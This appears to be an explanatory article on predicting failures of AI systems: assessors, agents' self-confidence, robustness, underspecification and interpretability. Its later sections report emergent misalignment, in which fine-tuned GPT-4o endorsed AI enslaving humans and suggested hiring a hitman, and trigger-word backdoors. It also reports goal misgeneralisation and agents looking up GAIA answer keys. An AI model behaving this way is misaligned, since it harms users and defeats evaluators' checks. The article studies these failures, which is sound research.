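People usually judge a model from a handful of its answers, but an assessor, a program trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly, can learn from thousands. *PredictaBoard* collected the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It converted the text of each question into numbers in four ways and trained three standard classifiers on each version for each language model, which produced 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor.

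The benchmark's rules forbid assessors from using the language model's answer, partly because a persuasive wrong answer could mislead an assessor as it can mislead people. Forecasting beforehand also avoids running the model on questions it would fail. Assessors may use the model's internal activity as it reads the question, but those in the 492 baseline pairs used only the question's wording.

The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the share of success-failure pairs in which the assessor gave the success the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the self-driving car's fog-checking forecaster would score about 0.85.

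On MMLU-Pro questions held back from training, most assessors did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and only a few came near 0.7. The best assessors reached about 0.15 on a rescaled Brier score, where always predicting the model's average accuracy scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. No method of converting the text into numbers was consistently better than the others.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

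An operator who has an assessor can reject the questions that the model is likely to get wrong. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the effect by plotting the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. To trace the curve, the operator gradually raises a threshold and rejects every question whose forecast falls below it. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, with nothing rejected, and ends by convention at 100% accuracy, with everything rejected. If the assessor is only guessing, the curve stays roughly flat until the end, because the accepted questions are no easier than the rejected ones.

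The predictably valid region is the share of cases the operator can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen tolerance. If the operator of the self-driving car tolerates failure on 10% of trips and checks for fog, they can accept the half of trips that are in clear weather. Without the fog check, every trip has the same predicted chance of failure, so the operator must either accept all trips, 37.5% of which will fail, or accept none.

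A less accurate system can do better on this measure. In an illustration from *PredictaBoard*, one system is right 66% of the time and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. Another is right 50% of the time, but its assessor has a better score, 0.029. The second pair ranks higher because its operator can accept more questions at a low error rate.

In the experiments, the best pairs kept a good-sized region when the operator tolerated 20% errors, which was not difficult because the most accurate language model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The region shrank sharply at tolerances of 10% and 5%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so an operator cannot use results from a lenient application to pick the best pair for a strict one.

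A modest assessor fails at strict error tolerances. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and its assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.7. The operator can then accept about 82% of questions at an error tolerance of 20%, about 24% at 10%, and only 3% at 5%. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% requires a threshold that a success is more than six times as likely to pass as a failure, and only the assessor's most extreme scores separate the two that well.

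The researchers then used 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench-Hard, a different benchmark, to test assessors trained on MMLU-Pro. The regions were smaller than on MMLU-Pro, and different pairs did best.

The models could be more predictable than these results show, because the assessors were deliberately basic. The researchers also trained small language models as assessors, but these did no better. *PredictaBoard* cites more encouraging work, including a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues, whose assessors forecast results on more than 100 tasks better than the language models' own confidence did. Better assessors would still face obstacles, because a small change of wording can alter a language model's answer, and success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject.

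### Forecasts from the demands of a task

The numbers that represent a question's wording are hard for people to interpret, and assessors that rely on them tend to do poorly on new material. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, replaces these numbers with ratings of what each question demands. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each running from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it combines. Ten easy additions, for example, need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give more chances for error. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

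In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is complete agreement.

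The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. They defined ability as the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It answered 90.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K, where problems typically have a demand level of 2, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands reach 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but the average score on one would have been a poor predictor of the score on the other.

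To forecast individual answers, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, on the 19 ratings. They compared it with a second random forest that used numbers representing the words in the question, and with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to forecast success from the text. They tested all three on questions from familiar tasks, on tasks absent from the training data, and on entire benchmarks absent from it. The 2025 version of *General Scales* gives these average AUROC scores, in which more accurate language models count for more:

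| Test questions | Rated demands | Word numbers | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings-based assessor was no better at ranking than the fine-tuned model, but it was better calibrated. Its stated probabilities missed the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. On new benchmarks, the average errors were about 4 and 12 points, respectively. Training the ratings-based assessor took four seconds per language model on a laptop-class processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. These times don't include having GPT-4o rate every question, including each new one that needs a forecast.

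An AUROC of 0.84 would be much more useful to an operator than one of 0.7. With the same bell curves and 75% accuracy, the region at 10% tolerance would grow from 24% of questions to about 65%, and the region at 5% tolerance from 3% to about 39%.

But the two studies measure different things. *PredictaBoard* trained and first tested its assessors on a single benchmark. The 20 benchmarks in *General Scales* range from chemistry problems, on which GPT-4o was right 27.2% of the time, to date arithmetic, on which it was right 98.9% of the time. An assessor can therefore rank many pairs correctly just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. The word-based assessor probably did this, since it scored 0.805 when it had seen every benchmark but below chance on new ones. The score of 0.747 on new benchmarks, where recognising the benchmark cannot help, is therefore the most useful one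 for a user whose questions differ from the test material.

Models varied widely around that average. For GPT-4o, the ratings-based score fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and was the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers suggest two causes. The benchmarks make very different demands, so leaving one out removes a region of difficulty from the training data. There were also too few extremely hard questions to show where the strongest models begin to fail.

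The second problem has since grown because o1 dates from 2024 and later models are much more capable. The researchers accept that the scales will need higher levels. They also limited the study to text, so its scores do not show how well the method would predict the performance of robots or agents that take actions.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, using the agents' own confidence ratings as forecasts. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100.

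This forecast comes later than an assessor's, so it cannot prevent a failed attempt, but it can show a person which results to check. The agent also has more information than the assessor, such as whether a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. The researchers chose this method because users of commercial models generally cannot see the models' internal probabilities through the standard interfaces.

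Calibration clearly improved. Earlier models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, was closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved less. It rose in newer models on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. A model's average confidence can therefore come to match a success rate of about 70% without the model getting any better at identifying the 30% of tasks it failed.

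Even the improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. The researchers plotted how accuracy changed as they dropped the least confident results, and most models' curves on τ-bench looked like those of random guessing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their failures there, while most models had some such ability on GAIA.

AUROC scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80.0%, scores 0.54, barely better than guessing. The agent with the highest AUROC, 0.75, has a success rate of 74.6%.

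Twelve of the 15 agents on the dashboard had worse Brier scores for their own forecasts than someone would get by repeating each agent's average success rate after every task. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, saying 80% every time gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The most accurate agent's own confidence ratings had a loss of 0.19. Forecasting from the average requires a record of past results, which a company would have if it had tested the agent before deploying it.

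Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look less predictable than it is. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that confidently solves such a task can be marked wrong and so appear overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. With so few tasks, however, the sampling error on an 80% success rate is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between agents on this benchmark could easily be due to chance.

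Agents could sometimes find the answers to the GAIA benchmark. Princeton University reports that the files given to the agents included the answer key, that file names revealed which benchmark was running, and that some agents went to websites hosting the solutions. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

### Five attempts at the same task

Success is harder to predict when the same agent succeeds at a task one day and fails it the next. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and compute a consistency score, on which an agent that succeeds four times gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or only 0.36.

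An early version of the paper misestimated variance and gave a score of zero to any task without five identical results, so its consistency figures are too low. The team corrected the error after four readers pointed it out. The corrected formula is biased upward. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, not 0, because some sets of five results are lopsided by chance.

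The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the choice of words, to zero where possible, but results still varied. One cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of calculation, which can change with the load on a server. A tiny difference early in a task can lead an agent to take a different action, which then changes its later actions. The agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in varying order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

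Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low in all the models. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time, which is a problem for an operator who needs the task done correctly every time.

The dashboard's figures look better for forecasting. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the most accurate agent scores 0.85. If that agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, it would average only about 0.49, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks that it fails most or all of the time. Variation between runs accounts for a Brier loss of only about 0.05, even after correcting for the small number of attempts. The agent's own confidence ratings had a loss of 0.19, most of which is therefore not due to chance. Someone who had watched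 the agent attempt each task several times could forecast the next attempt much better than the agent judges its own work, but only if the same task came up again.

Different users may describe the same task in different words. To test the effect of this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. According to the dashboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may start a different web search and build on the misunderstanding. Most agents coped well, however, when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of data. An operator who tests an agent with one wording therefore cannot assume that the measured success rate will hold when customers word the same request differently.

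### More capable models

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Their final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The dashboard still has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer, so it does not show whether the pattern has continued.

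Comparing the two trends needs some care because overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many models, so a third of their score had little room to rise. The separate results for calibration and discrimination are more informative than the average.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that capable enough agents will be reliable anyway in the case of an agent that never fails. Higher accuracy also brings some of the benefit before that limit. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its true outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)², and a forecaster who always states *a* has an expected Brier loss of *a*(1 − *a*). As accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the minimum consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81 and the expected loss falls from 0.16 to 0.048, so accuracy alone moves both measures towards their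 best values.

The researchers reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. They also argue that equally accurate agents can still differ in reliability, which the dashboard supports. Three agents with success rates between 79% and 80% have AUROC scores of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54, and five less accurate agents score higher than all three. Higher accuracy means fewer failures, but it has not reliably made agents better at identifying them.

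Predicting failures matters more when nobody reviews a system's output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can catch many of its mistakes, but nobody checks the refunds that an agent issues by itself. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for the assistant but unacceptable for the agent.

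## How learned systems behave outside their intended conditions

Outside its operating envelope, a learned system may lose accuracy gradually as conditions worsen. It may also give wrong answers with near certainty, so operators can't detect the errors from its confidence scores. Or it may remain capable but apply its skill to something its developers didn't want. A safety margin can allow for gradual loss of accuracy, but it gives little protection against confident errors or misdirected skill.

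### Gradual loss of accuracy

The network lost accuracy gradually on the brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, with a further drop at each step of brightening. A classifier combines evidence from many features of an image. Blur, glare or fog weakens that evidence or adds noise to it, but seldom removes it all. As the damage increases, the network tends to misclassify the images it had barely got right first, and clear-cut images only when the damage is severe. Accuracy over many images therefore falls smoothly, even though the label for each image changes abruptly.

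Recent large models still lose accuracy when images are altered or unfamiliar. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur like the view through textured glass lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, by 9.4%. Simulated frost lowered accuracy on a set of food photographs by 3.3%. The researchers could predict a model's accuracy under a perturbation by fitting a straight line to a score of its robustness. In *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, one model scored 97.0% on familiar images and 82.9% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would have scored 50%.

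A developer who has measured how accuracy falls with blur can set the limit of the operational design domain (ODD) where accuracy is still acceptable. But the measurement covers only the kinds of image damage that somebody thought to test.

### Confidence far from the data

Classifiers usually attach a probability to each label. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in ReLU networks, a very common family, this probability rises on inputs far from the training data, where an operator might expect it to drop. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

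Because each unit either passes its input or blocks it, the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the score for each class changes along a straight line as the input changes. Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The point crosses some boundaries, but eventually it enters an outer region that extends to infinity, and it never leaves. The score for class *k* there is

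f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The lead of the highest score over the rest grows in proportion to α. The network's last step, the softmax function, converts such leads into probabilities, so the probability of the top class approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical v_k. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break that condition.

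With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where *s* is one class's lead over the other. Suppose that *s* grows in proportion to distance and is 2 at some point, which gives a confidence of 88%. At three times that distance, *s* is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%; at five times, *s* is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The network has no training examples that far out, and its confidence rises only because it extends a line that it fitted elsewhere.

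Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the 88% becomes 73%, but the confidence still reaches 99.8% at six times the original distance. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers also misses these cases, because the confidence is high.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Classifiers that take sensor readings or other numerical inputs without such a limit are more vulnerable. Not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each score fades with distance from the training examples, so every class gets nearly the same probability far from the data (50% when there are two classes).

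Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar images by adding noise images to the training set and penalising any confidence on them. Confidence also fell on unrelated photograph collections, while performance on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later obtained a guarantee by adding an extra class that comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. Developers can therefore prevent near-certainty on inputs extremely far from the training data, but this does not make confidence accurate on moderately unusual inputs, such as a road in fog, which a deployed system is more likely to encounter.

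### Models that a test score cannot tell apart

Two models with the same test score can behave very differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced this to the way developers choose a model. Developers keep one that does well on held-out data from the training source. If many different models do equally well on that data, incidental details of the training decide which one the developers get. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified.

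Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions beyond that data, as an epidemic forecast shows. In the early weeks almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does a disease with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both fit the early case counts equally well, but under the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Doctors could determine which forecast is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

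To look for the same effect in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the parameters' starting values. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on ordinary images did not reliably predict its rank on pixelated ones.

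Two copies of the network gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images, although their scores were nearly identical. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed 51% of the time. A larger network that had first learned from a much bigger image collection was more accurate, but its copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on images with heavily reduced contrast as on ordinary ones.

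The same happened with a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that had checked the confidence scores on familiar cameras would therefore still not have known whether to trust them on a new one.

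Underspecification differs from a flaw in the training data that every high-scoring model will learn. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in that data, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and training with a new seed would not have helped. When a process is underspecified, one of several equally high-scoring models may cope with the new conditions, but developers need more information to identify it. A stress test with images from a new camera can supply that information, but only if someone has thought to test for that camera.

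Choosing by stress test also has difficulties. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on misleading cues. The researchers chose settings by average accuracy across groups, including rare ones, on validation data. Those scores overestimated final performance throughout, and on a hair-colour dataset they led to a setting that was not the best available. Some rare groups had so few examples that a model could get them right by chance.

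### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A system that takes actions can fail outside its intended conditions without losing any skill. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system has learned a goal that produced good results in training but differs from the one people intended.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

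During training, the agent earned the same reward for getting the coin as for running to the right-hand end, so the rewards did not favour either goal. This is another case of underspecification, here of a goal. The failure is harder to notice than a loss of accuracy, because the agent would still pass a test of how well it handles obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often, but developers can use this remedy only if they notice beforehand that the two goals coincide.

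### Broad effects of narrow training

Retraining a language model on one task can change its behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw.

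As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But its answers to unrelated questions had also changed. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

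In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. In the 2025 version, Betley, Tan and colleagues combined ten training runs with insecure code and six for each control, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. They conclude that the flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect, and that the apparent intent behind it matters.

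Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are diffuse and serve no particular goal. The practical danger is similar, however, because a company that fine-tunes a model for one task and tests only that task would conclude that the fine-tuning had succeeded. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when the request contains a certain word, so a test without that word would also miss the problem.

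Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, reckless sports tips and other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 13 datasets each. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any from the same field as the training data. If a behaviour occurs at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

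Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers has a shift of 0.5, because 60% is halfway between 20% and 100%, the worst possible rate.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models, which had trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly shifted. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did almost 7 points worse on ordinary tests. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to the fine-tuning method. The researchers added small trainable parts to each network, and in this model's unusual design those parts left a main information pathway untouched in 48 of its 64 layers.

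These results make the effect harder to forecast than it first appeared. Betley and colleagues had found almost no effect in weaker models, a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o, and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, which suggested that the effect grows with ability. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models they tested shifted least. They trained each combination only once, so they cannot say how much another random seed would change the order. The original eight questions also failed to detect much of the change in behavior. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

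Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. On one account, the model learns from the bad answers what kind of author to imitate, and applies that character everywhere. On another, the effects spread because training changes parts of the network that also happen to govern unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that was associated with a persona. Removing it from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing it only from the signal that updates the parameters left the rate at 26.6%. This is good evidence for the first account in that model,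 but Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on different models and data.

Some evidence suggests that developers could forecast how narrow fine-tuning will damage a model's alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

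### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a model's accuracy inside its domain predicts its accuracy outside it for many image tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them both on data from the training source and on data from a changed source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a straight line. This relationship is useful because developers already know how well a model works inside its domain.

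The linear relationship between inside and outside accuracy is clearest after a probit transform, which uses the bell curve to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer collection of similar photographs, inside accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in outside accuracy. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. The models lost accuracy on the changed data, but by a predictable amount. Old methods and modern neural networks lay on the same line, and more data or longer training only moved a model along it.

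Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified problem in which two classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. The change in conditions multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, and with many input dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(inside accuracy),

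where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy inside has about 87.5% outside, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. Four points gained inside bring about seven outside.

Studies since 2025 have found the same pattern in other settings. *CNS-Bench* (2025) altered images by continuously varying amounts and found that models' accuracy on the altered images rose with their accuracy on the originals. Larger models did better on the altered images because they were more accurate on the originals, not because they had more parameters. For language models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that prediction error on familiar text was a better guide to error on unfamiliar data than several geometric measures of the model's internals.

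Even where the rule holds, it can only forecast performance under conditions that somebody has already sampled. Fitting the line requires testing several models on labelled data from those conditions. After that, another model's score under its intended conditions is enough to forecast its score under the sampled ones.

The rule is also consistent with the experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50. A line through models of widely varying quality can be very accurate overall. But all 50 copies have practically the same inside accuracy, so any line would give them the same forecast and miss their differences on pixelated images.

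### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their finding that a model's accuracy under familiar conditions predicts its accuracy under new ones. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, tests models on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship. Accuracy on the original images explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. When the researchers used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. This fits their theory, which requires the change to preserve the overall pattern of variation in the data.

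In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on unfamiliar data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. As they trained classifiers longer on Camelyon17, accuracy rose slightly on images from familiar hospitals but fell on images from a new one. They saw inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. In one, a bird classification dataset, the test images reverse the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background gains accuracy on familiar data but loses it on the test. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they pooled different networks and compared them at a single stage of training. When they plotted their own results that way, the inverse pattern disappeared.

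Errors in the training labels can cause accuracy outside the intended conditions to fall as accuracy inside them rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained models on handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together, but with many they moved in opposite directions. In a further experiment, the relationship stayed positive when the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted every wrong label.

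A high average can also hide a group of outside cases on which, contrary to the rule, models with higher inside accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard outside test sets for such cases and found subsets that sometimes made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. Any such search will find some unfavourable examples by chance, but the subsets were coherent in content, and the researchers took steps to separate them from images that are simply hard.

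Another objection is that the line may be common in research partly because the tests are mild. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a test can reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue. When those conditions hold, the strong positive correlation should disappear. Most leading benchmarks still show it, so they probably do not change the cues enough to harm models that rely on them.

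In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn that when models are trained on much of the web, their training data may already include the kinds of image used as unfamiliar examples in a test. A good score may then show only that the test was inside the training distribution.

The evidence supports using models' accuracy inside the operating envelope to forecast their accuracy outside it when the new conditions weaken or blur useful cues without reversing misleading ones. The models should have learned from similar data with mostly correct labels, and they should differ enough in quality for a line relating the two accuracies to separate them. Even then, the forecast is an average that may be wrong for a particular group of patients or type of road. An operator needs some labelled data from outside the envelope to check most of these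 conditions.

Measurements of a model's internals may provide information that its test score does not. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) studied 116 large models for seven kinds of data and computed statistics summarising their internal structure. Within a group of similar models, the right statistic identified the more robust of two models in 92% of 454 comparisons. But the right statistic differed between groups, and a high value meant more robustness in some groups and less in others. The researchers chose each group's statistic by calibration, so someone with a new type of model would not know beforehand which one to use.

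## Why the inside of a learned system is hard to understand, and whether prediction needs it

Nobody can explain a large neural network the way an engineer can explain a braking system, by describing what each part does, how the parts work together and what will happen if one of them overheats. Anyone who has the network's files can read every number in them and compute statistics from those numbers, but that doesn't provide this kind of explanation. Several obstacles prevent it, and people disagree about whether predicting a network's behavior requires overcoming them.

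### A mechanism without a design

The author of a program helps later readers by dividing it into parts, naming them and perhaps writing down what each is for. Even without notes, readers can often guess the reasons for the author's choices. Training provides no such help, because it keeps whatever adjustments reduce the error, whether or not a person could describe what they do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained model to a living organism, whose intricate mechanisms come from the simple principles of evolution.

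The number of parameters is another obstacle. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, has about 70 billion. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take about 2,200 years. Size would not matter if a short summary existed. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any network has parameters, yet a simple law relates its pressure to its temperature, because the molecules are interchangeable for this purpose. A network's parameters are not interchangeable in this way, and nobody has found a comparable law for what a network will answer.

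### More concepts than neurons

Language models are hard to understand partly because most of their neurons, units that each compute one number from the numbers before them, respond to several things that seem unrelated. Lindsey and colleagues attribute these mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

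Suppose that a network has only two neurons to represent three concepts: dogs, rain and French text. It can give each concept its own combination of activity in the two neurons, allowing negative values for simplicity:

dogs = (1, 0), rain = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87).

Drawn as arrows, the three concepts' pairs of numbers point 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron and adds the two products. It treats a total of zero or less as "absent". If the text is only about dogs, the totals for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly detects only dogs. If the text is about dogs in the rain, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network correctly detects both concepts, though more weakly. If all three concepts are present,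 the activities cancel to (0, 0), and the network detects none of them.

The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most things people write about. It also works better in larger networks, because they have room for more directions that hardly interfere with one another. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1%.

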